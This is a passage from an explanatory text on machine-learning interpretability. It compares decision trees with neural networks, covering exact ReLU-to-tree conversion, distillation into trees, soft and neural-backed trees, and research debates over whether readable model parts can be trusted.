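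Participants also tried to reverse the network's answer by changing one feature. For wines, they succeeded 43.6% of the time after studying weights and 26.8% after studying a tree. Some of the failures are due to the explanations, because a change that reverses the imitation's answer may not reverse the network's. But the results are consistent with the other two studies' finding that working out what would change a decision is harder than following it.

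### Whether the names can be trusted

The readable parts of a model usually have names, and the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that most of the readability comes from those names. His example is a small network of causes in which the season affects both the rain and a sprinkler, and either can make the pavement wet and slippery. The names make the diagram look easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't use them. If someone replaced the names with random strings, the model would give exactly the same answers, but a reader would no longer know what it was about.

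Wentworth thinks interpretability means connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world, and labelling them doesn't make that connection. A part called "tree" may respond to something other than trees. Checking that it detects trees is the same problem as checking that a unit in a neural network does. Wentworth even sees an advantage in neural networks, because their unlabelled parts don't give anyone a false sense of understanding.

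Piltaver and colleagues found that respondents rated trees with meaningful names 1.5 points more comprehensible, on a scale from −3 to 3, than the same trees with meaningless names. Even the names of inputs can mislead. In the pneumonia data, the "heart rate" feature was zero for most patients.

The argument is weaker for the loan tree than for a large model, because the bank can check "income" against a payslip. It is much stronger for features that a training program created, because nobody decided beforehand what they should mean.

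In a reply to Wentworth's post, Steven Byrnes agreed with the main point but thought the title went too far. If a probabilistic model solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to interpret. But if the probabilistic model needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, the difference hardly matters, because people can interpret neither.

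Other commenters argued that a structured model has an advantage even at equal size. An analyst knows from the start that a Bayesian network produces its answers through a set procedure for combining probabilities, whereas discovering that a neural network was carrying out such a procedure would be great progress. This seems a fair point, although the analyst would still have to find out what the Bayesian network's individual nodes represent.

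Game engines and epidemic simulators were given as examples of symbolic models that are huge but understandable. But people wrote those programs and chose what each variable would mean. A symbolic model that could do everything a large neural network does would probably also have to be trained, and then its variables would have no names.

A model can be too large for a person to follow even if every part is correctly named. One commenter imagined converting a large neural network into a Bayesian network with a billion nodes, each accurately described. Reading the descriptions at one a minute would take about 1,900 years. The commenter guessed that the conversion would close at most 0.5% of the gap between what people understand now and what they would need to understand before trusting such a model with critical decisions.

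### Whether large trees are interpretable at all

A similar disagreement arose under Barnett's post, *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*. One commenter, who considered large trees and neural networks equally uninterpretable, objected to calling decision trees interpretable while using the blank-paper test, which large trees fail. Barnett answered that small trees are certainly interpretable and large ones much less so. The commenter replied that any reasonably accurate tree for a complex task, such as classifying images, will be large, even if the training program favours small ones. If so, knowing that a model is a decision tree is little help in judging whether anyone can understand it.

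Barnett's post also mentions the researcher Daniel Filan, who works towards what Filan calls mechanistic transparency, which means understanding a program's internal structure well enough to know how it behaves on any input. In a discussion with Filan, a commenter suggested that a small decision tree has this property, as does minimax, a game-playing algorithm that assumes the opponent will always make the best reply. The commenter thought a large decision tree might lack it, even though people can find out why the tree gave a particular answer. Filan agreed, depending on how large the tree is.

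The commenter asked which kind of transparency is more useful, using chess as an example. A human player explains a queen move as a way to become more aggressive and bring in a bishop next. The explanation for a minimax program's move is that the program compared 918,912 moves and countermoves and picked the one with the smallest possible loss. Filan thought the player's explanation would be better for finding mistakes in chess, while the minimax explanation would be better for finding flaws in the method, partly because it applies to every position.

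Filan wants such general accounts because developers have to judge a system before release, when they don't yet know what situations it will encounter. A critic doubted that this is feasible, because people with years of computer science training don't understand a laptop at this level, even though engineers designed laptops to be understandable and others wrote textbooks about them. Filan replied that only the developers need the understanding, and that too few people have tried for anyone to know how hard it is.

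### Checking a path and surveying a model

As the first section noted, an applicant can follow one path through a tree too large to take in as a whole. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) measures a tree's global complexity mainly by its number of leaves, each of which corresponds to one rule, while the tree's depth limits the local complexity of a single decision. A full tree of depth 20 has 1,048,576 leaves, but no applicant faces more than 20 tests. Piltaver and colleagues' respondents took about 18 seconds to classify an animal. Tracing every path at that speed, which is optimistic for paths this long, would take more than 200 days without a break.

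An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs only the path their case took through the decision tree. The path lists the values that the tree used, which the applicant can check against payslips and bank statements. A program can shorten the path by removing any tests that the decision did not need. The rest of the tree could be enormous without making this harder, because each case reaches exactly one leaf.

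Other models don't always allow this. In an unordered set of rules, two rules may give opposite answers for the same person, so one matching rule doesn't settle the decision. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) links being free of such defects to easily computed explanations, and finds the defects in models from well-known software. In a boosted ensemble, an applicant has to follow a path through every tree, and Liu and colleagues point out that in deeper ensembles even a single rule may be too complex to interpret.

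To find out how to get the loan, a refused applicant needs to know more than the path that led to the refusal. If their debt ratio falls below a limit near the top of a deep tree, the case moves to a different branch with its own tests and may be refused again, so they have to follow that path too. This may be one reason people find questions about changed inputs so hard, and it's a good reason to let a program search for the smallest change that would get the loan approved.

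Ruling out a behaviour requires checking the whole model. Suppose the bank promises never to refuse anyone who has no missed payments and a debt ratio below 0.20. A thousand correctly explained approvals can't prove this, because a single leaf elsewhere in the tree could still lead to a refusal. Nobody has to read all the leaves, because a program can check whether such an applicant could meet the conditions of any leaf that ends in refusal. With a million leaves, this should take a computer seconds. For large ensembles, as an earlier section explained, no known method is fast in every case.

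The program can check only what someone thinks to ask, and only in terms of the model's own features. To find out whether addresses stand in for race, an auditor needs data on where people of different races live, which the tree doesn't contain. The pneumonia researchers learned about the asthma pattern because they could read a rule about it in the model. In a tree with a million leaves, the same pattern could be spread over thousands of paths, and a doctor would probably have to suspect it before asking a program to look for it.

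## Converting a trained neural network into a decision tree

A bank that doesn't want to replace an accurate neural network with an additive model or a small tree could try to convert the network into a tree, either exactly or by imitation. Exact conversion rewrites the network's arithmetic as a series of tests, so the tree gives the same output as the network. Imitation trains a new tree on the network's outputs. This tree can be much smaller than an exact conversion, but it will sometimes disagree with the network.

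### From units to tests

Exact conversion works for networks whose units replace negative totals with zero. Engineers call this function ReLU, short for rectified linear unit:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Take a network with two inputs, two units and the output

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

A unit is on if its total is positive and off otherwise. Each unit therefore becomes a yes/no test, and the two tests lead to four leaves:

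| x₁ − x₂ > 0? | x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2x₁ − 1 |
| yes | no | x₁ − x₂ |
| no | yes | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| no | no | 0 |

For the input (0.8, 0.5), both totals are 0.3, so both units are on. The formula in that leaf gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which is also the sum of the two units' outputs. Unlike the bank's tree in the earlier sections, this tree tests combinations of features, and its leaves contain linear formulas instead of fixed answers.

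Further layers add more tests. Suppose a third unit computes ReLU of the first unit's output minus the second's. Where both are on, its total is (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 − 2x₂, so the new test is whether x₂ is below 0.5. The other three branches need no new test. Where only the first unit is on, the total is x₁ − x₂, which is always positive there. The total is always negative where only the second is on, and zero where neither is. Three units have eight on/off combinations, but only five can occur here, so the tree has five leaves.

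The same substitution works for any number of layers. On a given path, a network with two hidden layers computes

W₃ A₂ W₂ A₁ W₁ x

where the W's are the layers' tables of weights and each A has a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. (An extra input that always equals 1 takes care of the constants.) Multiplying everything out leaves one set of weights on the original inputs, which is the leaf's formula.

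Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, gives an algorithm for building the tree and extends the argument to networks for images and sequences. In one example, a network with two hidden layers of two units each learned y = x² from 5,000 points between −2.5 and 2.5. Its units multiply negative totals by 0.3 instead of replacing them with zero, but each still has just two linear pieces. The full tree has 16 leaves. Many of its tests are redundant, such as whether x is below 0.32 on a branch where x is already below −1.16. Five leaves remain after cleaning:

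| Range of x | Output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This tree explains the network, including its faults. Aytekin points out that the boundaries are not symmetric around zero, so the network has not learned that x and −x have the same square. Near x = 0.11 the output is about −0.23, although a square can't be negative. At x = 10, far outside the training data, the last formula gives about 32 instead of 100.

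### How many leaves a network needs

A ReLU network with n units has at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units could already produce 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Many of these patterns may be impossible, though. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit cuts the space of inputs along a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, not eight. With n units and d inputs, the number of regions is at most

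Σ C(n, i), for i from 0 to d

For the network with two units and two inputs, the bound is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions. For 100 units and ten inputs it is about 1.9 × 10¹³, which is far below 2¹⁰⁰ but still too many for a person to read. Even with the four inputs of the loan application, 100 units can make 4.1 million regions. A one-layer network with randomly chosen weights reaches the bound, so these counts are not just worst cases.

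Depth can increase the number of linear pieces much further. A layer of two units can fold the range from 0 to 1 in half by computing 2x up to the midpoint and 2 − 2x after it. Each further such layer folds the result again and doubles the number of pieces. Ten of these layers use 20 units to produce 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 units produces at most 21.

Trained networks have far fewer regions than this growth would produce. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that the average number of regions in a randomly initialised network has an upper limit that does not depend on depth, provided that its weights are reasonably well behaved. For a network with n units and d inputs, where n is much larger than d, the number is roughly nᵈ/d!. For three layers of 32 units and two inputs, that is 96²/2 = 4,608, and the networks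 in their experiments started training with about that many. When Hanin and Rolnick trained these networks to memorise 5,000 random points with random labels, a task for which extra regions should be useful, the number of regions rose only by a small factor.

Hanin and Rolnick argue that a unit must switch on and off many times to create many regions. This requires the weighted sum of its inputs either to swing widely or to change in close coordination with its bias, and ordinary training seems to produce neither.

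The number of regions is small only compared with the maximum for deep networks. A deep network with 100 units and ten inputs would still have on the order of 10¹³ regions, about as many as a single-layer network. Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions only along lines and planes through the input space. When a network has more inputs than units, as a small image classifier does, their limit on the number of regions is again 2ⁿ.

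### Building only the branches that data reach

Most of these regions contain no actual cases. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, present a method called RENTT that builds only the branches that the data reach. It passes every record through the network, notes which units are on and creates nodes for the patterns that occur. Each tree performed exactly as well as its network:

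| Task | Units in the two hidden layers | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of a number | 8 and 4 | 39 |
| Californian house prices | 8 and 4 | 159 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 8 and 4 | 169 |
| Car evaluation | 8 and 4 | 398 |
| Forest cover type | 64 and 32 | 7,638,684 |

The last network is tiny by current standards, but its tree has more than seven million nodes. The forest data contain 581,012 records, so the tree has about 13 nodes per record, too many to serve as a summary. The first tree is also larger than necessary. One test and two formulas completely describe the absolute value of a number, but RENTT reproduces all the network's units, even any that contribute nothing.

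RENTT is much faster than an earlier exact method. In tests on small networks, the earlier method's running time grew with roughly the 19th power of the number of hidden units, while RENTT's grew with a power between 1.3 and 1.5. Monke and colleagues extrapolate that RENTT could convert a network with 10,000 hidden units in 3 to 30 minutes, using 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, but they did not test it at that size. They also derive the conversion for image and sequence networks, but their software handles only fully connected ones.

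Leaving out unused branches also means that the tree is guaranteed to match the network only on the records that Monke and colleagues used to build it. A new case may switch on a different combination of units and have no path in the tree. A program can add the missing path if it still has the original network. Removing only the branches that no input could reach would make the tree match the network on every input, but would take much more time and memory.

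### Why an exact tree can explain so little

Monke and colleagues themselves say that their trees are too complex to understand, and size is only part of the reason. In the loan example from the first section, one unit would become the test

0.05 × income − 2 × debt ratio − 0.5 × missed payments + 0.1 × years in the job > 0

People understand income and missed payments, but a weighted sum of them doesn't correspond to a familiar concept. A single test in the forest tree can combine 54 features, and a test on a small photograph would combine thousands of pixels. Tests further down the tree are no simpler, because they are also weighted sums of the same inputs, with different weights on every branch.

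The paths are also long, because each hidden unit adds a test to every path unless that test is redundant. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) describes the region around one input with 2N linear inequalities for a network with N hidden units. An applicant refused by a network with 1,000 hidden units would get an explanation with up to 2,000 inequalities before any simplification.

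Monke and colleagues instead suggest reading only the formula in the leaf. Its weights show how the output responds to small changes in each feature, and multiplying a weight by the feature's value gives that feature's contribution. They call the result a ground truth explanation, and it is exact within one region. But a change that someone cares about may lead into another region. In the two-unit network, the formula for the input (0.8, 0.5) is 2x₁ − 1, so x₂ appears to have no effect. Yet raising x₂ to 0.9 switches off the first unit, and lowering it to 0.1 switches off the second. Either change raises the output from 0.6 to 0.7.

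Monke and colleagues also used the equivalent trees to test other explanation methods. They applied SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, to each network and its tree. On classification tasks, the two sets of explanations differed by 14% to 277%. Exact Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs, so they should be identical for two models that always give the same outputs. The SHAP results may differ because SHAP mixes feature values from different records, creating artificial cases that may have no path in a pruned tree. If so, the comparison is weaker evidence about SHAP than it seems.

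### What single-feature tests cost

Tests on one feature at a time would be easier to read, but they can't reproduce most networks exactly. For example, if a network answers "yes" whenever x₁ is greater than x₂, its boundary is diagonal. A tree with single-feature tests can only approximate that boundary with a staircase, which leaves some error however many steps it has. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a staircase with 25 steps needs 50 leaves and gives the wrong answer for 1% of inputs.

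Features that take only the values 0 and 1 have no diagonal boundaries, so an exact tree always exists. It may be enormous. Parity is the question of whether an odd number of n such features equal 1. Changing any one feature changes the answer, so a leaf can't be right for every case that reaches it unless its path has tested all n features. Each leaf then covers a single combination of values, and the tree needs

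2ⁿ

leaves. For 20 features that is 1,048,576.

A network can compute the same function with 20 units. Let s be the number of features that equal 1. Then the sum

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − …

continued to ReLU(s − 19), is 1 for odd s and 0 for even s. Converting this network exactly gives only 21 reachable leaves, one for each possible count. The tests are easy to read too, because "the number of ones is above 10" is a weighted sum that people have a name for. So mixed-input tests are not always unreadable, but a trained network rarely comes with such names.

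Trees can also be hard for networks to represent. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studies networks with one hidden layer, using a measure of how complicated a function's shape is. An ordinary tree's output jumps between 0 and 1 at the edge of each box, which makes it infinitely complicated by this measure. With more than one input, it remains so even if the jumps are replaced with ramps. Blurring the jumps in all directions makes the complexity finite, but it then grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Kumar also distinguishes matching a tree's scores from matching its decisions, since a smooth score can fall on the correct side of a threshold without copying the jump.

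In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee avoid the problem by using a ReLU network's slopes, which are constant within each region, as the output. They prove that such networks are equivalent to decision trees, and that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves whose tests combine several inputs. Twenty units can thus represent more than a million leaves because the branches share weights, but writing the tree out in full loses this compactness.

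### Groups of regions as units of meaning

Understanding the network may not require reading the whole tree. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, propose looking for meaning in groups of neighbouring regions. They call each region a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and label it by which units are on and off. Two regions that share a boundary differ in one unit, so they usually have similar formulas. A network can treat two inputs alike by placing them in nearby regions.

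The researchers grouped words in their contexts by the on/off pattern they produced in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Some groups had a recognisable theme, such as "http" and "https" in an early layer and terms for groups of patients in a later one. In an image classifier, region boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between those of the same class. The difference was small, but it grew in layers closer to the output and did not appear in an untrained network.

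A third prediction was less accurate. If region boundaries limit where a pattern of activations keeps its meaning, scaling a layer's activations up or down should change the predicted class mainly where boundaries are dense, but the class often changed where they were sparse.

Black and colleagues are unsure whether regions are useful enough to justify their added complexity. They used a standard statistical method to find weighted sums of activations, which also mostly had a single theme and are simpler to work with. Regions cannot be split into features that a person can understand separately. An image showing a dog, grass and a fence falls into exactly one region, so a description based on regions needs a separate entry for every such combination, just as a tree needs a separate leaf.

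### Why softmax attention breaks exactness

The conversion relies on the network being linear once we know which units are on. Networks with smooth activation functions, which curve instead of bending at a point, aren't linear in this way. Aytekin treats these functions as having infinitely many linear pieces, which makes the tree infinitely wide even for one unit, and suggests approximating them with a few pieces instead. The tree then represents a different network from the original, even if their outputs are close.

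Language models have the further complication of attention, which combines information from different words. For each word, the model computes scores s₁, s₂ and so on for the words it can draw on, and the softmax function turns them into weights:

weight of word i = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

An attention layer outputs a weighted average of numbers the model has computed for each word, with weights given by a softmax of the words' scores. For two words with values 1 and 0 and scores s and 0, the output is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), a smooth curve that no finite set of linear formulas can reproduce. Computing the scores also involves multiplying quantities from different words, so even when every ReLU unit is fixed as on or off, the output is more complicated than a weighted sum of the inputs.

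Hardmax attention puts all the weight on the highest-scoring word. In the example, it outputs 1 if s is positive and 0 if s is negative, which is a single test. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) constructs hardmax transformers that compute certain piecewise linear functions exactly, then shows that softmax versions can come as close as desired if the scores are multiplied by a large enough number. For s = 0.1, multiplying the scores by 100 raises the softmax output from 0.52 to 0.99995. This result is about networks that someone designs, whereas the scores in a trained language model already have a scale, and increasing it would change the model's answers. Black and colleagues also leave open how to describe attention in terms of regions.

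### Training a tree to imitate a network

Imitation avoids these obstacles because it uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works whatever the network's internal structure. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) cites Craven and Shavlik's 1995 work as an example of approximating networks with small trees. Their program, Trepan, became the template for many later methods. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) includes ANN-DT and Trepan-Plus among its references.

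Trepan grows a tree from the top, as an ordinary tree-learning program does, but labels the cases with the network's answers. Because the network can label any case, Trepan can generate artificial cases that satisfy all the conditions on a branch, so it doesn't run short of data near the leaves. It first splits the leaves where a split is likely to most increase the tree's fidelity to the network. Its tests can also combine conditions, such as "at least two of these three are true", to express some functions that would otherwise need many single-feature tests.

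A small tree can't match every function, however much data it is trained on. For example, a parity network computes whether an odd number of its yes/no features are "yes". If all combinations of 20 such features are equally likely, any tree that tests at most 19 of them on each path will match the network exactly half the time. The artificial cases also need to resemble real ones. Otherwise the program may use its limited number of tests on combinations of features that no real applicant has.

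### Soft trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, changed the tree as well as the training data. At each node of a soft tree, the probability of taking the right-hand branch is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

where w·x is a weighted sum of the inputs and b is a constant. A total of 2 gives an 88% chance of going right. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. Because a small change in a weight changes the output slightly, a program can adjust all the tests together, as it does with a network's weights, instead of choosing them greedily from the top.

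During training, some nodes could start sending nearly every case the same way and stop learning, so Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven splits. They weakened the penalty at lower levels of the tree, where an uneven split may be right. To make a prediction, they followed only the most probable path. Averaging over all leaves was slightly more accurate, but each explanation would then have had to include every node in the tree.

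The distilled trees learned from a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions. The predictions carry extra information, since a network that gives a handwritten 3 some chance of being an 8 shows which digits it resembles. The table gives the accuracy on new cases:

| Data set | Soft tree trained on labels | Distilled soft tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
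| Connect4 (game positions) | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letter (measurements of capital letters) | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

On MNIST, distillation closed about half the gap between the tree and the network, but the distilled tree still made four times as many errors as the network. On the letters, it closed only about a sixth of the gap.

Frosst and Hinton propose using the tree to make predictions, so its path is a faithful explanation. Fidelity, or how often the tree agrees with the network, would matter if the network made the predictions and the tree only explained them. The paper doesn't report fidelity, but the two models' accuracies put bounds on it. On MNIST, the models must disagree on at least 2.45% of images, the difference between their accuracies. They can disagree on at most 4.03%, the sum of their error rates, because at least one of them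 is wrong whenever they differ. For the letters, they disagree at least 14.9% of the time.

The tests are easier to interpret than most weighted sums because Frosst and Hinton chose data that people can look at. In a soft tree of depth 4, one node separates 3s from 8s, and its weights form an image that highlights the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In the Connect4 tree, the first test separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. People can get an impression of what each MNIST test detects by looking at its image, but they can't rerun the decision by hand, because each image has 784 pixels and the eight tests on a path in the full tree involve 6,272 weights. Tests on tables of numbers, such as the letter data, can't be viewed as pictures.

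### Copying a control policy

It is harder for a tree to imitate a network that makes a series of decisions, such as how to move a paddle in a video game. One different move can lead to a position the network would never have reached, so the tree has no examples to learn from there. If its mistakes are independent, a tree that matches 99% of the network's moves has only about a 37% chance of matching 100 in a row.

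VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), deals with this by letting the tree play. It records the positions the tree reaches, adds them to the training data along with the move the network would make in each, and grows a new tree. It also gives more weight to positions where a bad move would hurt the result more, using the network's estimates of how well each move will turn out.

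The trees performed as well as the networks on several simple control tasks, including a version of Pong that supplies the positions of the ball and paddles instead of the screen's pixels. Because trees consist of simple tests, Bastani and colleagues could also use automated solvers to prove that one tree never loses a toy version of Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. These proofs apply only to the tree, not the network it copies, so they are useful if the tree replaces the network.

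Metis, a system that Meng and colleagues presented in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2020), applies a similar method to computer networks. One of its targets is a neural network that chooses the quality of the next few seconds of a video stream. The resulting trees performed almost as well as the original networks, and engineers could use them to find faults and make adjustments. In both projects the inputs were a modest number of meaningful quantities, such as speeds or download times, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would work for controllers that use camera images.

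### Training the network to suit a tree

An alternative is to train the network so that a small tree can imitate it. Wu and colleagues call this tree regularization in *Beyond Sparsity* (2018). Their training program minimises

prediction error + λ × average path length

The path length is the average number of tests per case in a tree grown to imitate the network. A larger λ pushes the network towards behaviour that a shorter tree can imitate. Growing a tree involves abrupt choices, so the program can't directly compute how a small change in the network's weights would affect the path length. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate the path length from the weights.

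They tested the method on data that included medical records of patients with sepsis and HIV. When the decision paths were short enough for a person to read, the regularized networks predicted better than ordinary decision trees of similar size. The trees agreed with the networks for most patients, but the method does not explain the cases where they disagreed.

The network's entire advantage in accuracy comes from the patients on whom it and the tree disagree, and for these patients the tree explains the network's decision incorrectly. Suppose the network is right for 85% of patients and the tree for 81%, and they disagree about 10%. On a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Only the network must then be right for 7% of all patients and only the tree for 3%, which accounts for the 4-point difference in accuracy.

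The penalty also doesn't limit how the disagreements are distributed. They could be scattered borderline cases or concentrated in one group. In the pneumonia data from an earlier section, a tree could have had high fidelity while leaving out asthma, because patients with asthma were a minority. A doctor reading that tree would not have seen the pattern that most needed correcting.

A hospital could run both the network and the tree, show the tree's path only when they agree, and pass the other cases to a doctor. That prevents the most obvious errors, although the two models may still reach the same answer for different reasons. Publishing which patients the disagreements affect, along with the tree's overall fidelity to the network, would also be useful.

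### When a small approximate tree exists

Bressan and colleagues ask which functions a small tree can approximate at all. They fix a set of allowed tests and a yes/no function, such as a network's decisions, and measure a tree by its depth. The tree has to reach any desired accuracy, whatever the distribution of cases. For sets of tests that are simple in a standard technical sense, such as all straight-line cuts, they prove that there are only three possibilities:

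- Some distribution of cases makes it impossible to reach every desired accuracy.
- A tree can reach any accuracy under any distribution, but no formula based on the accuracy alone limits its depth.
- One fixed depth is enough for every accuracy and every distribution.

Their example is a function that outputs "yes" inside a circle of radius 1. If the tests use only the horizontal coordinate, a tree can't separate a point inside the circle from one directly above it, outside the circle. If cuts can run in any direction, the tree can approximate the circle as closely as desired, but it needs ever more cuts as the cases get closer to the edge. If there are no cases between the circle and a larger one with radius 1.1, eight cuts can separate all the cases, because an octagon fits between the two circles. If the gap is a tenth as wide, 23 cuts are enough.

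Surprisingly, Bressan and colleagues prove that nothing lies between the second and third possibilities. If a function can be approximated by trees that grow at some slow rate as the required accuracy rises, then trees of a fixed depth are also enough.

The result shows only that a tree of fixed depth exists, and that depth may be large. Parity on 20 yes/no features belongs to the third group because a tree of depth 20 is always exact, but that tree has over a million leaves. Bressan and colleagues also don't address how to find the tree or how much data or computing time that would take. A small tree might imitate a bank's network very well, but the bank could have no practical way to find it.

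### Looking for a tree inside the network

Boix-Adsera addresses the search problem in *Towards a Theory of Model Distillation* (2024). Learning a decision tree from labelled cases alone can be slow when features matter only in combination. With a trained network, a program can also examine the activations, and it might find the tree's intermediate steps there if the network has already computed them.

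The method relies on a version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store meaningful quantities as weighted sums of their activations. For the bank's loan tree, this would mean that some weighted sum is close to 1 for applicants with fewer than two missed payments and a debt ratio above 0.40, and close to 0 for everyone else. Every other partial path through the tree would have a similar sum.

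The program begins with single conditions and checks which ones it can compute from the activations in this way. It adds another condition to each one that passes, checks again and drops those that fail, so it doesn't have to try every combination. Finally, it assembles the surviving paths into the tree that best matches the network. Boix-Adsera proves that for trees of limited depth, the running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of features. The known methods for learning trees from random examples have no such guarantee in general.

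The guarantee applies only if the network represents the tree's partial paths internally, and a network can give the same answers as a tree without doing so. Every activation in the 20-unit parity network depends only on the number of ones in the input. No weighted sum of these activations is enough to determine whether the first feature is 1, so the program would stop at its first step, even though a tree with the same answers exists.

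## Decision trees joined to neural networks

The trees in the previous section either imitated a network or replaced it. Another approach keeps the network and structures its decision as a tree. The network still turns an image or text into activations, and the tree divides the final step, or the whole computation, into a visible series of choices.

### Neural-backed decision trees

The last layer of an image classifier has one list of weights for each class. To score the class "cat", it adds up the previous layer's activations, weighted by the cat weights, an operation called an inner product. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, replace this layer with a tree in four steps:

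1. A program groups the classes by their weights. It repeatedly joins the two most similar classes or groups until all of them meet at the top of the tree. Each group gets the average of its classes' weights.
2. At each node, the program takes the inner product of the image's activations with the weights of each branch, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities.
3. Further training adjusts the network so that the tree's decisions become more accurate.
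4. The program looks for a name for each node in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. For a node above "cat" and "dog", the most specific noun that covers both is "mammal".

Suppose the class scores for an image are 5.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog, 3.4 for car and 3.0 for truck. Because a group's weights are an average, its score is the average of its classes' scores, which is 3.0 for the animals and 3.2 for the vehicles. The first node therefore gives "animal" 45% and "vehicle" 55%. The next two give "cat" 98% of the animal branch and "car" 60% of the vehicle branch. Taking the likelier branch each time would lead to "car". Wan and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities along each path and pick the leaf with the highest product:

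cat: 0.45 × 0.98 = 0.44

car: 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33

This lets the tree recover from a doubtful early decision, but it makes the path a less complete explanation, because "cat" is chosen only after comparison with all the other leaves. The example also shows that the tree adds little to the network, since every probability in it follows from class scores that the last layer would have computed without the tree.

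The extra training matters because ordinary training separates single classes but not groups of them. Wan and colleagues minimise

β × (error of the class scores) + ω × (error of the path probabilities)

and increase ω as training goes on, because the class weights mean little at the start. For ResNet18, a common image network, leaving out the second term lowers the tree's accuracy on CIFAR100 from 77.1% to 61.9%.

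CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000. The first three rows below are for ResNet18, and the last is for a version of EfficientNet. The ordinary tree is grown greedily on the network's activations.

| Data set | Original network | Network after tree training | Neural-backed tree | Ordinary tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
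| CIFAR10 | 94.97% | not reported | 94.82% | 93.97% |
| CIFAR100 | 75.92% | 76.96% | 77.09% | 64.45% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.13% | 66.55% | 64.23% | 52.09% |
| ImageNet | 77.23% | not reported | 76.60% | not reported |

The neural-backed trees are about as accurate as the original networks. This comparison slightly favors the trees, because the extra training also improves the network itself. On TinyImageNet, the retrained network scores 2.3 points higher with its ordinary last layer than with the tree.

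The names of the tree's nodes are less reliable than its predictions. The tree groups classes that the network represents similarly, so birds can end up with planes, which also appear against the sky. WordNet has no noun for things that share a setting, such as fish and boats. In *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020), their introduction for a wider audience, the researchers say they could name only some of the nodes in an ImageNet tree.

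Wan and colleagues also tested the node names on objects from 71 classes that the CIFAR10 tree had never seen. The "animal or vehicle" node sent 74.8% of the images down the correct branch, while the original network picked a class on the correct side for 66.1%. For the split between carnivores and hoofed animals, the tree scored 67.8% and the network 51.4%. These results suggest that the names are partly accurate, but the "animal or vehicle" node still misplaced a quarter of the unfamiliar objects, so it does not reliably detect animals.

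### What people gained from the explanations

In one survey, participants saw three images, one of which the model had misclassified, and tried to find the mistake. One group saw the tree's decisions, such as "animal (90%), mammal (95%)", but not the last one, and was right in 237 of 600 responses. Another group saw class probabilities and saliency maps, and was right in 87 of 600. Wan and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but picking an image at random would give about 200 correct responses. The trees helped a little, and most of the difference came from people doing worse than chance with saliency maps. About 37% of the tree's errors happen at the last decision, which participants could not see, so some mistakes could not be found from the decisions shown.

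Another survey used photographs so blurred that people classified only 27% correctly without help. Participants then saw two conflicting predictions, one explained by a tree path and the other by a saliency map. Each model was right for 30% of the images, but people followed the tree in 52% of responses and the other model in 28%. When both models gave the same answer and participants chose which explanation to trust, 65.9% of those with a preference chose the tree, rising to 73.5% when the answer was wrong. Wan and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of greater trust. But people agreed with the tree far more often than it was right, so a path of sensible words may persuade them even when the model is wrong.

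### Trees that look for patches

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) presents ProtoTree, a decision tree that has a small patch from a training image at each node and tests whether a new image contains a similar patch. For example, ProtoTree classifies a bird with a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye as a scarlet tanager.

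As in the prototype networks from an earlier section, the comparison happens inside the network. For bird photographs, the network produces a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 256 numbers in each. The patch, or prototype, is also a list of 256 numbers. The program finds the cell closest to it and computes

similarity = e^(−distance)

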